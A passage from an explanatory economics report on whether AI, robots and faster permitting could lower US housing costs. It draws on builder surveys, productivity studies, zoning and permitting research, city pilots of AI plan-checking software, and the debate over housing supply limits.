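The latest builders' survey is *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025), from the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), a trade group. In autumn 2024, NAHB emailed 4,000 builders and asked them to break down the price of the typical single-family home each had built that year. Only 41 sent usable answers. Their average home sold for $665,298, about $150,000 more than the Census Bureau's average for new homes, partly because the survey gives small builders, who may build more expensive homes, as much weight as large ones. Each cost's share of the price is therefore a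 better guide than its dollar amount.

The survey does not separate wages from materials. Brian Potter of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and Chad Syverson separated them in *Building Costs and House Prices* (2025), using data from the cost-estimating company RSMeans. They put installation, which is mostly labour, at 43 percent of building costs and materials at 57 percent. The table applies that split to all the survey's construction costs except design and fees.

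| Part of the price | Average cost | Share of price (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished lot | $91,100 | 13.7 |
| Materials | $228,800 | 34.4 |
| Site labour | $172,600 | 25.9 |
| Architecture and engineering | $6,500 | 1.0 |
| Permit, impact and utility fees | $20,300 | 3.0 |
| Builder's overhead | $38,200 | 5.7 |
| Financing | $10,200 | 1.5 |
| Marketing and sales commission | $24,600 | 3.7 |
| Builder's profit before tax | $73,000 | 11.0 |

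The lot's average share looks low partly because builders build most where land is cheap. It was 17.8 percent in 2022 and 23.6 percent in 1998, though different builders answer the survey each time. The fees row covers only what builders pay directly for permits and connections, while NAHB (2026) estimates that all regulation accounts for 26.4 percent of a new home's price.

### What AI and robots could take off the price

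If AI halved the cost of design and of running the builder's office, which together come to $44,700, the saving would be about $22,400, or 3.4 percent of the price. This estimate is high because overhead also includes costs such as insurance that software does little to reduce.

If robots also did a third of the site work at no cost, they would save another $57,500, or 8.6 percent of the house's price. The total saving would lower the price from $665,300 to about $585,400, or 12 percent. If the robots cost half as much as the workers they replace, the total saving would be 7.7 percent. With free robots, the price would fall by nearly 14 percent if builders and real estate agents kept taking the same percentages of it, because the dollar amounts they take would shrink too.

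If every home in the country became 12 percent cheaper, the median home would cost about 4.4 times the median household income instead of 5. That is a much smaller fall than prices halving every two years, and the percentage would be lower where land is expensive. If the same house were on an $800,000 lot, the same dollar saving would be less than 6 percent of the price.

Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, doubts that robots in sawmills and cement works would also make materials cheaper. Large factories already produce lumber, drywall and concrete efficiently, and these are among the cheapest manufactured products by weight or volume. Their low price also makes them hard to replace. Many builders want an alternative to drywall because it takes a long time to install, but every substitute so far has cost substantially more.

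### From new homes to all homes

New construction adds only about 1 percent a year to the U.S. housing stock. Builders complete around 1 million single-family homes a year, plus apartments, and the country has nearly 150 million homes of all kinds.

A builder whose costs fall by 12 percent has no reason to charge 12 percent less while buyers still pay the old price for similar homes nearby. He builds more, and prices fall as the extra homes accumulate. With the demand elasticity of 0.7 used earlier, a 12 percent fall in prices requires about 8.4 percent more homes than there would otherwise have been. If cheaper construction raised building from 1 percent of the stock a year to 1.5 percent, adding those homes would take about 17 years. Until then, builders and the people who sell them land would keep much of the saving. Prices might fall sooner if buyers expect the extra homes and refuse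 to pay the old price.

Raising construction by half would itself be difficult. Few US areas have sustained the 1.5 percent annual rate that Buchholz and colleagues assumed, and Glaeser and Gyourko find that the response of construction to prices has weakened significantly over the past fifty years.

### Fifty years of poor productivity

Anyone who forecasts that AI will make building much cheaper also has to explain why so few earlier technologies did. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* that value added per worker, which is output minus the cost of what firms buy in, was about 40 percent lower in construction in 2020 than in 1970. In manufacturing, output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

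Construction productivity has declined for so long that it suggests a fault in the statistics, so Goolsbee and Syverson looked for one. Three separate counts of construction workers agree closely and show no break in the late 1960s, when the decline began. Goolsbee and Syverson also found no shortage of investment, since the industry's capital has grown slightly faster than the whole economy's since 1950.

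The price index that statisticians use to adjust construction spending for inflation is a more likely source of error. After 1970 it rose 5.47 percent a year, while the economy-wide index rose 3.37 percent. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the economy-wide index instead, construction productivity grew almost as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. Whether the measured decline is real therefore depends on whether construction prices really rose that much faster. Wages, materials and profit margins explain very little of the difference. Either builders became less efficient, or buildings improved in ways that the index misses and that did not require more expensive inputs.

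Productivity can also be measured without a price index, by counting houses. In the early 1990s, builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 houses a year per employee, and in the five years to 2020 they completed 2.35. Because houses got bigger, floor space per employee still rose about 0.5 percent a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy. The 40 percent fall is therefore uncertain, but even the most favourable measure shows very slow progress.

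### Small builders and the 60 percent calculation

*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) finds that homes built per construction worker were flat from 1900 to 1940, rose sharply after the Second World War and plummeted after 1970. The paper's 2024 version puts general contractors' output at 0.96 homes per employee in 1939 and 0.98 in 2022. These figures are lower than Goolsbee and Syverson's because they include contractors who build offices and shops. Over roughly the same period, annual output per car worker rose from about 5 cars to about 25.

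Their explanation is land-use regulation. Small projects get approved more easily than large ones, so projects shrink. A manager can oversee two sites of a hundred houses more easily than a hundred sites of two, so firms shrink as well. A small firm has less reason to pay for a new method, because it spreads the cost over fewer homes.

Homebuilding is a small-scale industry. About two-fifths of the people who build new single-family homes work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 percent of manufacturing workers. In the 1950s the Levitt company, which mass-produced suburbs, had a project covering 6,000 acres, while the median parcel that developers bought for single-family homes between 2013 and 2018 was seven acres. After 1970, patents per employee rose sharply in manufacturing and declined in construction.

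Builders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. D'Amico and colleagues assume that half of the link between size and productivity exists because being larger makes firms more productive. On that assumption, US home builders would be about 60 percent more productive if their sizes were distributed like those of manufacturers.

The 60 percent gain depends heavily on the assumption that half of the link between firm size and productivity is causal. Efficient builders may grow because they are efficient, and large builders may choose flat, open sites where anyone would work faster. If only a quarter of the link were causal, the gain would be roughly half as big. Looser rules alone would not produce firms the size of car makers. Moving from rules like Atlanta's to rules like San Francisco's is associated with only about 5 percent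 less revenue per construction worker. US regulation also can't fully explain the industry's weak productivity, since Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction productivity fell in 16 of 29 countries between 1996 and 2019.

If the 60 percent productivity gain is right, each home would need 37.5 percent fewer hours of site work (1 − 1/1.6). That would save about $64,700 on the survey's average house, or 9.7 percent of the price. Larger firms using existing methods could save about as much as robots that did a third of the work at no cost.

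### Potter's objections

Potter thinks homes per worker is a flawed measure. New houses have grown from around 1,500 square feet to over 2,500, and a bigger house takes more work. Renovation's share of residential construction spending has also roughly doubled since 1970, to nearly half, and renovators count as construction workers although they add no homes. If they went from a quarter of the workforce to half, homes per worker would fall by a third even if the people building new homes worked as fast as before.

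Measures of dollar output have a similar weakness, because a shift between types of building can look like a change in efficiency. Potter cites a 1985 study that attributed most of the 1968–1978 productivity decline to workers moving from heavy civil projects into house building.

One way around this is to count labour hours. A Bureau of Labor Statistics study found that 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of labour in 1962 and 82 in 1969. Estimates from modern cost guides come to about 86.5 hours. Today's houses have more bathrooms, better insulation and stronger framing against wind and earthquakes, so some of those hours go into improving quality.

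Studies of individual tasks have mixed results. One covering 200 tasks between 1976 and 1998 found that productivity rose on average. Potter's comparison of 40 tasks, using cost guides from 1954, 1985 and 2003, found no improvement. He nevertheless concludes that productivity has been flat or falling for decades, because nearly all the measures show this even though they have different flaws.

### Why prices and building costs part company

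If AI did break this pattern, house prices would still have to follow building costs down, but they have tracked those costs less and less closely as both have risen. Potter and Syverson compared the two using RSMeans cost estimates and a federal index that tracks repeat sales of the same homes. They found that house prices have risen over 60 percent more than building costs since 1975.

In the late 1980s, differences in the growth of building costs accounted for about a third of the differences in home price growth between cities. In every period since 2000, differences in cost growth have accounted for less than 4 percent.

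Building costs look more important when comparing the levels of costs and prices instead of their growth. In 2024, building costs explained 24 percent of the variation in median home prices across the 100 largest metropolitan areas. They explained 59 percent of the variation in new-home prices per square foot. But some of this relationship may exist because expensive housing pushes up the wages that builders have to pay.

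The useful comparison is between a home's price and its production cost, which is the cost of construction plus a normal builder's margin and what the land would cost if no rules restricted building. Suppose that comes to $450,000 for a certain house. How much a $40,000 saving on construction lowers its price depends on the city:

- **Price near production cost:** The house sells for about $450,000, because builders add homes whenever it sells for more. Cheaper construction eventually brings it down to about $410,000.
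- **Price far above production cost:** The house sells for $900,000, because the rules allow fewer homes than people want. The price hardly moves, and the saving goes to landowners, as in the earlier apartment example.
- **Price below production cost:** The house sells for $350,000 in a city that has lost people or jobs. Few builders work there, and a $40,000 saving still leaves them with a loss, so it changes little.

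The relationship between new home prices and building costs varies widely among American cities. New homes sell for 98 percent more per square foot in Miami, and 88 percent more in San Jose, than expected from local building costs. In Chicago they sell for 48 percent less than expected, although its building costs are the fourth highest of the 74 areas compared. Between 1980 and 2024, building costs rose faster than house prices in 33 of 128 cities.

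Glaeser and Gyourko (2018), in *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply*, find that coastal home prices pulled away from construction costs between the 1960s and the 1990s, when building became far harder in places whose economies were growing fast. Potter and Syverson are more cautious about the cause. They list tighter restrictions as one possible reason, and Syverson told Chicago Booth Review in *Why Are Home Prices So High?* that it isn't clear exactly why the connection has weakened. Whatever the cause, something other than construction sets most of the price of housing in San Jose, and robots on building sites would not change that.

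### Factories, robots and software on site

Building homes in factories is an old idea for making them cheaper. The federal government tried to industrialise home building around 1970 through Operation Breakthrough, but the programme failed. Potter writes that factory construction has generally not brought substantial efficiency gains.

Much of the reason is transport. A factory has to break the house into parts small enough for a truck, strengthen them to survive the journey and join them on site. A crew that builds on site avoids these steps. Shipping costs also limit a factory's customers to those within about a day's drive, which is why mobile homes come from dozens of plants around the country instead of a few very large ones.

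Home building also has little use for machines that repeat one task, because sites and rules vary so much. Americans buy about 15 million cars a year, compared with around 1 million new single-family homes spread over different slopes, soils and climates. The country has roughly 20,000 permitting jurisdictions, each with its own requirements. A robot that could adapt to each site, as a carpenter does, would avoid both this problem and the shipping costs. This is the best reason to think that AI could succeed where factories failed.

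There is little sign yet that AI has made construction cheaper. In September 2025, Potter still described cheap robots as something that could help in theory. Power tools, roof trusses, drywall and prefabricated windows all saved labour and came into wide use. Construction costs kept rising, though perhaps more slowly than they would have otherwise. A machine that does one task well may have no greater effect than these did.

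Software is easier to use for office work than for work on site, but it might also help on site indirectly. Builders rely on fairly sparse drawings and leave the rest to their subcontractors' habits and know-how. A new method therefore requires extra design work and training up front, and a misunderstanding can ruin the budget. AI that produces complete drawings cheaply would reduce the cost of the design work. But it would not speed up changes to building codes, which their publishers typically revise every three to five years and states adopt later. Some states still use versions from 2012 and 2015, and plumbers' unions have lobbied against plastic pipes that other workers can install easily.

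Construction costs have so far risen. Builders in the NAHB surveys spent $114 per square foot in 2019, $153 in 2022 and $162 in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Materials for the same house cost 6.7 percent more in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to NAHB's *Cost of Materials Rises, Especially for Smaller Builders* (2026). For the average house in the table, that increase is about $15,300, or two-thirds of what a builder would save by halving design and office costs.

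These figures don't rule out savings by particular firms. A builder that finishes houses faster because of AI scheduling software would hardly show up in a survey of 41 companies, and the productivity series end too early to capture much use of recent AI.

### Data centres and the supply of electricians

The AI boom may also raise the cost of building homes by increasing competition for workers. Data centres and houses both need a lot of electrical and cooling work. Wiring, plumbing, and heating and cooling systems, excluding fixtures, cost $81,500 for the average house in the survey. Together with a small miscellaneous item, they made up 19.2 percent of construction costs in 2024, up from 13.4 percent in 2013.

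If 43 percent of that $81,500 is labour and competition from data centres raises these trades' pay by 20 percent, the house would cost about $7,000 more to build, or roughly 1 percent of its price. That would cancel nearly a third of the saving from halving design and office costs. Delays could cost more than the higher wages, because drywall can't go up until the wiring is in, and the builder pays interest in the meantime.

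The evidence that data centres are drawing workers away from home building is mixed. NAHB reported in September 2026 that labour shortages in home building were spreading. But pay growth for residential building workers kept slowing in the second quarter, which NAHB attributed to softer home building and weaker demand for workers. If data centres were drawing away large numbers of these workers, builders should have had to raise pay faster to keep them. Average pay may hide a shortage limited to electricians, because a data centre needs far fewer framers and roofers. That shortage could also grow if home building recovers while the data-centre boom continues, since a new electrician takes years to train.

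## How zoning and permits hold back housing, and what AI can speed up

Even with free robots, a builder would need a site where the city allows homes and a permit to start work. Some rules limit how many homes can go on a site, and others make the builder wait and pay for approval. AI can shorten some of the wait, because part of it comes from people checking drawings and sending them back for correction. It cannot raise a height limit, because that takes a political decision.

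### One apartment project in Los Angeles

Suppose a developer wants to buy a 20,000-square-foot lot in Los Angeles and build apartments that each take up 1,000 square feet of floor area, including halls and stairs. She first checks the zoning code, the local law on what can be built where. If it allows only detached houses on lots of at least 5,000 square feet, she can build four houses. If it allows apartments, several other limits apply at once. These numbers are invented, but zoning codes commonly contain limits of these kinds.

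| Rule | Illustrative limit | Homes it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Density | One home per 600 square feet of land | 33 |
| Floor area | Floor space up to 1.5 times the size of the lot | 30 |
| Height and lot coverage | Three storeys on 40 percent of the lot | 24 |
| Parking | 1.5 spaces per home on the open land, at 350 square feet a space | 22 |

A builder whose strictest limit is the city's parking rule can build 22 homes. If the city abolished that rule, she could build only 24 because of the height limit. Loosening one rule may therefore add very few homes.

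To fit 30 homes, she asks for a fourth storey and for one parking space per home, so her project needs an extra stage of approval. *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) describes two stages in Los Angeles. In the planning stage, also called entitlement, officials judge whether a project suits its surroundings and have discretion to refuse it. In the permit stage, staff check the drawings against written codes and have to approve plans that comply. Projects with fewer than 50 homes can skip the planning stage if they ask for no exceptions, but about three-quarters of those with 20 to 49 homes go through it because exceptions are so often requested.

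Opponents can appeal a planning decision to one of seven area commissions, whose politically appointed members hold public hearings. About three in four projects with five or more homes also face some review under the California Environmental Quality Act, and one in five of those reviews leads to a separate appeal. Projects near the coast may also need a state commission's approval. In surveys, California planners report that builders often abandon proposals at one of these steps.

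Smaller approvals can take time too. *How do you get a housing permit in California?* (Christopher, 2026) follows Tanner Blackman, a consultant whom builders pay to get projects approved. A Los Angeles board let one of his clients truck away dirt but restricted the hours so much that the work would take six weeks longer. To change the hours, Blackman had to argue against the board's approved plan before the city council.

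The next step is plan check, in which several departments compare the drawings with the rules on structure, fire safety, plumbing and energy. The developer can apply for plan check before the planning stage ends, but she generally can't get the building permit until then. Even with the permit, she may have to wait for an electrical connection. *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply* (Gabriel and Kung, 2024) reports that people in the industry described getting one as a major bottleneck.

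The developer could have avoided the planning stage by settling for 22 homes. Low limits therefore cause some of the delay by pushing builders to ask for exceptions. If the city allowed 30 homes on the lot, she could build the extra eight without a hearing.

### What builders pay for land with permits

Some Los Angeles landowners get a project approved and then sell the lot with its plans. Agents call such land "ready to issue". The buyer can start building at once, but has to build that exact design or go through approval again. These sales came to $353 million across the county in 2024, and in some neighbourhoods they make up a quarter of land sales. Most of the sellers seem to be investors who specialise in getting permits.

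Buyers pay extra for land that already has permits, and this premium shows what skipping the permit process is worth to them. The median vacant lot with permits cost $948,000 and the median lot without them $299,000, but that gap overstates the premium because lots with permits tend to be in denser neighbourhoods, where land is more expensive anyway.

Soltas and Gruber followed lots that came up for sale more than once between 1995 and 2024. Suppose a lot is priced at $400,000 without permits and, a few years later, at $720,000 with them, while prices of lots that never got permits rise 20 percent over the same years. The lot would have been worth about $480,000 without permits, so approval added about $240,000, or 50 percent. To find out which lots had permits, Soltas and Gruber had an OpenAI language model read the agents' descriptions. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 92 percent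 of the listings it classed as fully approved.

They found that approval raises the price of vacant land by 50 percent on average, with a standard error of 5 points, or about $48 per square foot of land. Prices show no trend until about two years before approval, when they start to rise as agents begin to mention that permits are in progress. This timing suggests that the permits, rather than an already improving neighbourhood, raised the price. Controlling for neighbourhood change lowers the estimate by about 6 points.

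On the imaginary lot, $48 per square foot comes to $960,000, or $32,000 for each of the 30 homes. Some of this pays architects and engineers for drawings. Their work costs about 12.6 percent of the value of unapproved land, and a builder would pay some of that in any city. The fees that cities charge before issuing a permit are only 1.2 percent of that value.

Approved land also gets built on sooner. Four years after the purchase, about 35 percent of comparable projects that started without permits were complete, and the share was about 10 percentage points higher for projects on approved land. This evidence is weaker than the price evidence because it compares different lots, and developers who buy approved land may be faster for other reasons. The market in approved land also doesn't shorten the approval process, since it only shifts the wait from the buyer to the seller.

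Soltas and Gruber split the 50 percent premium into the cost of waiting and the cost of the work involved. At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, the time saved and the lower risk of never finishing would justify a premium of 27 to 45 percent. Waiting therefore accounts for at least half of the 50 percent premium, and it could account for all of it.

They also estimate how much of the gap between home prices and construction costs comes from permitting. In their model, developers bid up approved land until its price equals that gap. If a lot is worth $100 without permits and $150 with them, permitting accounts for $50 of the $150, or a third. Their estimate for Los Angeles is 32 percent. The rest is the value of the land without permits, which reflects both zoning limits and demand to live there.

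Permitting in the county adds almost nothing to construction costs in the fifth of neighbourhoods where the gap is smallest, and about 85 percent where it is largest. But in some of the most desirable areas, homes sell for more than four times what they cost to build, so faster permits alone would not make them cheap.

A 30-home building takes about 4.2 years from application to completion in Los Angeles County, roughly twice as long as in Raleigh or Fort Worth. Matching their pace would save developers the equivalent of 21 percent of construction costs. Soltas and Gruber calculate that if the whole saving went into land prices, land in Los Angeles would cost up to 25 percent more. Tenants would gain only if faster approval led to more homes.

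### How much more builders would build

Gabriel and Kung estimated this effect using records of all 2,677 apartment projects that Los Angeles permitted between January 2010 and November 2022. Approval took roughly 18 months, about 37 percent of the nearly four years an average project needed. They simulated cutting both the average approval time and its unpredictability by 25 percent, which would save an average project four or five months.

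Projects already under way would finish sooner, freeing developers to start new ones. Gabriel and Kung find that this alone would raise the rate of housing production by 11.9 percent, which they treat as a lower bound. Shorter and more predictable approval also makes new projects more attractive. With that effect included, production would rise 33 percent.

Los Angeles built 84,000 homes from 2010 to 2019. It would have built about 10,000 more under the lower estimate and about 28,000 more under the higher one. The state wants the city to add 457,000 between 2021 and 2029, so even the larger increase would leave it far short.

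The 33 percent figure is also less certain than the 11.9 percent figure because it depends on how developers would react. Gabriel and Kung's theoretical model limits the number of developers but not the number of sites where zoning allows apartments. Soltas and Gruber cite research that found the city's latest permitting reforms had little apparent effect on construction.

### San Francisco's two medians

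The reported time for a permit depends a lot on how the city counts it. *Post-Entitlement Permitting in San Francisco*, a March 2026 report by the city's Budget and Legislative Analyst to the Board of Supervisors, gives two median times for permits that add new homes.

The 280-day median covers every such permit the city issued between January 2024 and 12 August 2025, no matter when the builder applied. Before 2024, builders usually applied for planning approval and the building permit at the same time, which means many of the 280 days were part of the planning stage.

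The 114-day median excludes the planning stage. It also covers only permits that builders both applied for and received in that period, which leaves out many of the slow cases. A permit requested on 1 July 2025, for example, counts only if the builder received it within 42 days. The typical wait for the building permit alone is therefore probably longer than 114 days, and builders who need planning approval wait longer still.

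The analyst also collected figures from other cities for roughly 2024 and 2025:

| City | Days to a building permit | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 280 | Median for housing, including some planning time |
| San Francisco | 114 | Median for housing, only permits filed and issued in the period |
| Denver | 274 | Average for housing |
| Seattle | 185 | Median for housing |
| San Diego | 134 | Median for housing |
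| Washington, DC | 93 | Average, not limited to housing |
| Austin | 91 | Median for housing, without site plans |

Austin looks fast partly because its 91-day figure leaves out the separate site-layout approval that projects with more than four homes need. That approval took 465 days on average, so the 91 days greatly understates the wait for an apartment developer.

City staff spend only a small part of this time on any one review. Across all San Francisco building permits, the median first review by a single department took 15 days, and the median later review took three. New housing typically needs three rounds, which would total 21 days at those medians, but a round can last longer because it ends only when the slowest department finishes. The rest of the time goes to departments that start late and to applicants revising their plans or arranging finance. San Francisco's records don't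 show how much of the delay is the city's. In Honolulu, a permitting official said that applicants have the plans for at least half the time, according to Aloha State Daily's *DPP to launch new permitting software Aug. 4* (2025).

Software that reads plans instantly would therefore save little unless it also reduced the number of rounds. The analyst suggested that San Francisco look into using AI to check whether applications are complete. It also suggested a much simpler tool that the city lacked, a single checklist of everything an application must contain.

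### Seattle's test of AI plan checking

From March to October 2025, Seattle tested whether AI could cut the number of review rounds by letting applicants fix mistakes before the city sees them, according to the city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*. CivCheck's software uses AI to turn forms and drawings into data, then applies fixed rules to it. The test covered townhouses, single-family houses and other small homes. Larger buildings fall under a more complicated code.

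CivCheck's employees loaded real applications into the tool, and city reviewers compared its results with their own. No applicants used it. This is better evidence than a sales demonstration because the city's staff judged the results and the report gives the counts.

Seattle first screens permit applications for missing or incomplete documents. CivCheck ran 34 of these checks on 29 applications, which reviewers had sent back for a total of 90 recorded reasons. The checks covered 55 of those reasons, and CivCheck found 48 of the 55. The city reports this as 87 percent accuracy. Measured against all 90 reasons, CivCheck found 53 percent.

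Staff then review whether the design obeys the codes. The 92 percent figure comes from this stage and measures how often CivCheck matched the reviewer's final decision across 1,262 checks on 57 applications. In 1.9 percent of checks, it flagged something the reviewer accepted. In 6.4 percent, it passed something the reviewer wanted corrected. That is about 81 missed corrections, or 1.4 per application, and a single one is enough to send an application back.

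If an application contains ten mistakes and the software finds eight, the applicant can fix those, but the city will still return the application for the other two, and another round takes about a month. The fixes save the reviewers some work but may not save any time. An average of six teams also review each design in parallel, so a quicker zoning review doesn't shorten the round if the structural engineers take longest.

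The city modelled what the tool would have done to waiting times:

| | Without the tool | With the checks tested | With much wider coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for completeness, median days | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Screening, average rounds | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Review of the design, median days | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Review of the design, rounds | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

These estimates assume that applicants fix every mistake the tool finds. The last column also assumes that software can do all the completeness checks and remove one round of design review. Seattle thinks automating the completeness checks is the more realistic of the two. It recommended a voluntary live trial of those checks only.

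The codes limit how much the software can do. The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* mentions thousands of requirements, some of them probably hard to automate, and concludes that simpler codes would make the checks work better. Staff also use judgement. CivCheck called for a land survey in four cases where reviewers had waived it, including a project on a steep site where all the work was inside an existing basement.

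### Results from Los Angeles, Austin and Honolulu

Other cities report bigger savings, but from weaker comparisons. In each case the figures come from governments that had already adopted the tool.

Los Angeles uses software from Archistar, an Australian company, for rebuilding homes destroyed in the January 2025 fires. LA County (2025) opened its pilot to owners of single-family homes, so it provides little evidence about apartments. *Governor and LA Rises announce new online resource* (California Governor's Office, 2025) reports that county staff spent 54 percent less time on near-identical rebuilds that came with an Archistar report than on those without one, and 36 percent less on other rebuilds. Owners chose whether to use the tool, and those who did may already have had better drawings.

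The announcement also reports that rebuilding permits came through nearly three times as fast as house permits did before the fires. Most of that speedup can't be attributed to the software, because the state had suspended environmental and coastal review for these homes, and local agencies had hired more staff and removed other reviews.

Archistar itself promises much more. In the slides for a public workshop, LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), the company says its software can cut the wait from 12 months to one or two, or to none where a city lets the software approve plans. The county's part of the slides lists what the tool can't yet check: structural plans and calculations, energy documents, and mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. Instant approval isn't possible as long as people have to review those.

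Austin also uses Archistar. The City of Austin's *Residential Plan Review Pre-Check Tool* reports that the tool halved the time staff spent on zoning review in preliminary testing. According to Smart Cities Dive, a city official said in 2025 that Austin had seen no critical errors. The time savings help the city, but as in Seattle, they shorten the applicant's wait only if zoning was holding up the application.

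The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting found that applications screened by the AI tool CivCheck took an average of 32.5 days and 1.4 rounds to review, compared with 73 days and 3.4 rounds for others. They also needed 7.7 corrections instead of 23.5. The comparison covers only 19 permits with CivCheck and 17 without, and the applicants who tried it may have been more careful to begin with. Hawaii Public Radio's *How the AI tech required for residential permits works* (2026) reports that the tool's supporters claim a 70 percent cut in review time, but the city's own figures show a 55 percent cut.

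Since September 2026 Honolulu has required CivCheck for eligible residential projects, according to the Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept 1*. The next figures should be more informative because careful applicants will no longer be the only ones using it, but they will still be hard to interpret because the city has also replaced its whole permitting system. Newsday reports that after the switch the department at one point closed its counter to clear a six-week backlog.

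### What a faster plan check is worth

The developer with the 30 apartments might save 40 days if the Honolulu result held for her project. Suppose her lot cost $1.92 million without permits, so that a premium of $48 per square foot adds 50 percent to the price. At 10 percent a year, holding that money for 40 days costs about $21,000, or $700 per home. Full approval was worth $32,000 per home, so the faster plan check would save about 2 percent of that amount. She would save more if she had already spent heavily on design, or if the tool made the approval date more predictable.

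A larger saving would have to come from the planning stage. AI could cut the cost of drafting environmental studies and replies to comments, but hearings would still take place on fixed dates, and officials could still refuse projects. Cheaper drafting could also help opponents, who could write long, technical objections without hiring a lawyer. This effect has not been measured, but if it led them to appeal two in five environmental reviews instead of one in five, many projects could lose more time to appeals than they gained at plan check.

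## Whether supply limits explain high housing costs

Faster permitting would lower rents only if limits on building keep rents high. Most housing economists think they do, at least in the most expensive American cities. Since 2025 three economists, two of them at the San Francisco Fed, have argued that the evidence is much weaker than their colleagues believe. The answer also affects whether home buyers in expensive cities would gain less than buyers elsewhere if AI made construction cheap.

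### The case for supply limits

Saiz (2010) produced the most widely used estimates of housing supply elasticity for American metropolitan areas. He used satellite data on slopes and water to measure how much land builders could develop in each area, and related the elasticities to geography and regulation. He found that most areas economists regard as hard to build in are severely short of usable land.

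Between 2000 and 2020, real house prices rose about 50 percent in the areas he rated hardest to build in and about 10 percent in those he rated easiest. But the hardest places also tend to be attractive. Coastal California has strict zoning and steep hills but also good weather and well-paid jobs, so its prices might have risen quickly whatever its zoning rules.

Glaeser and Gyourko report that the American housing stock grew 4 percent a year in the 1950s and 0.64 percent a year in the 2010s. Twenty years ago they sorted the country into expensive coastal cities where building was hard, declining industrial cities where few people wanted new homes, and growing Sunbelt cities where building was easy. They now find that the Sunbelt cities have become much more like the coastal ones.

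| Metropolitan area | Growth in homes per year, 1970s (%) | 2000s (%) | 2010s (%) | Real house prices in 2024 compared with 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 9.1 | 3.5 | 1.0 | Nearly double |
| Miami | 7.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | Nearly triple |
| Atlanta | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 32 percent higher |
| Dallas | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | Over 50 percent higher |
| Los Angeles | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | More than double |
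| Detroit | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | About the same |

Prices rose as construction fell, which points to limited supply. If people had wanted fewer new homes, prices should have fallen too, as they did for a while in Detroit. Land has not run out either, since the median Phoenix neighbourhood has fewer than 3.5 homes per acre. Suburban building has changed most. The share of Miami's new homes built in attractive, low-density areas with higher prices fell from 44 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s.

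The evidence that regulation caused the slowdown is weaker. Construction became less responsive to prices, especially in places that score as strict on the Wharton index, a survey-based measure of land-use rules. Glaeser and Gyourko call regulation the most natural explanation but offer no further proof. Other possible causes are the cost of building a home, which is about 25 percent higher in real terms than in the early 2000s, and the decline of the home-building industry, which lost more than half its firms and jobs between 2004 and 2022. Glaeser and Gyourko reply that the slowdown began long before the 2008 financial crisis.

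House prices also overstate the shortage of shelter. The St. Louis Fed's *When Houses Outrun Paychecks* notes that falling mortgage rates between 2000 and 2021 let households spend more on a home even when wages grew slowly. Cheap credit raises what people will pay to own a home much more than what they will pay to rent one, and Glaeser and Gyourko agree that rents have risen less than prices in many expensive cities.

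### A test of prices and quantities together

If supply limits explain why some cities are expensive, the same growth in demand should raise prices more and add fewer homes in cities where supply is more constrained. Louie and colleagues tested this prediction in about 300 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2020. They used four measures of how hard it is to build: Saiz's elasticities, newer elasticities built up from neighbourhoods, the Wharton index, and the share of a home's value that comes from the building rather than the land. For each measure, they split the areas at the median and compared how prices and the number of homes responded to growth in total income (income per person times population).

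The table shows how large the difference should have been. It assumes that total income grows 20 percent and that people want 1 percent less housing for each 1 percent rise in its price. The elasticities of 1.5 and 3.6 are the averages for the harder and easier halves in a simulation that Louie and colleagues based on Saiz's numbers. The last row uses an elasticity of 1 because their own estimates were all around 1.

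| | Supply elasticity | Rise in prices (%) | Rise in number of homes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder half, if Saiz is right | 1.5 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Easier half, if Saiz is right | 3.6 | 4.3 | 15.7 |
| Either half, on Louie and colleagues' estimates | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The harder half should therefore have had nearly twice the price growth, but Louie and colleagues found no such difference. In both halves, an extra percentage point of income growth went with an extra 0.5 to 0.6 points of house price growth. The associated growth in homes and population was also the same in both. They found no difference in rents, rooms per person or commuting times either. The result held when they compared the hardest quarter of cities with the easiest, and when they extended the analysis back to 1980.

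One of their extra checks did find a very small effect. When they used Saiz's elasticities as a continuous scale, they found that giving San Francisco Houston's elasticity would have lowered its house prices by about 4 percent over 20 years and increased its number of homes by about 0.4 percent.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2025) also uses San Francisco and Houston to explain the finding. Real house prices grew 2.4 percent a year in San Francisco and real income per person grew 2.2 percent, compared with 1 percent and 0.83 percent in Houston. Over 20 years, San Francisco's prices rose 61 percent and its incomes 55 percent, while Houston's prices rose 22 percent and its incomes 18 percent. Relative to incomes, prices rose 3 or 4 percent in both places, as one would expect if the two cities could supply housing equally easily.

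Counting population growth as demand changes the comparison between Houston and San Francisco. Houston's population grew about 2 percent a year over those decades and the San Francisco area's well under 1 percent, so total income grew roughly 3 percent a year in both. In Houston, that growth led to many more homes and modest price increases, much as the standard view predicts. One pair of cities can't outweigh 300, but this pair supports Louie and colleagues' argument less than they suggest.

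### The objections

In a comment on the paper, economist Michael Wiebe argues that total income depends partly on how much a city builds. A city that blocks new homes keeps newcomers out, so its population and total income grow less and demand there looks weak. On Econlib, Scott Sumner compares the paper to a claim that Europeans use less gasoline because they drive small cars, not because gas taxes are high, when the taxes are one reason the cars are small. Salim Furth makes a similar objection.

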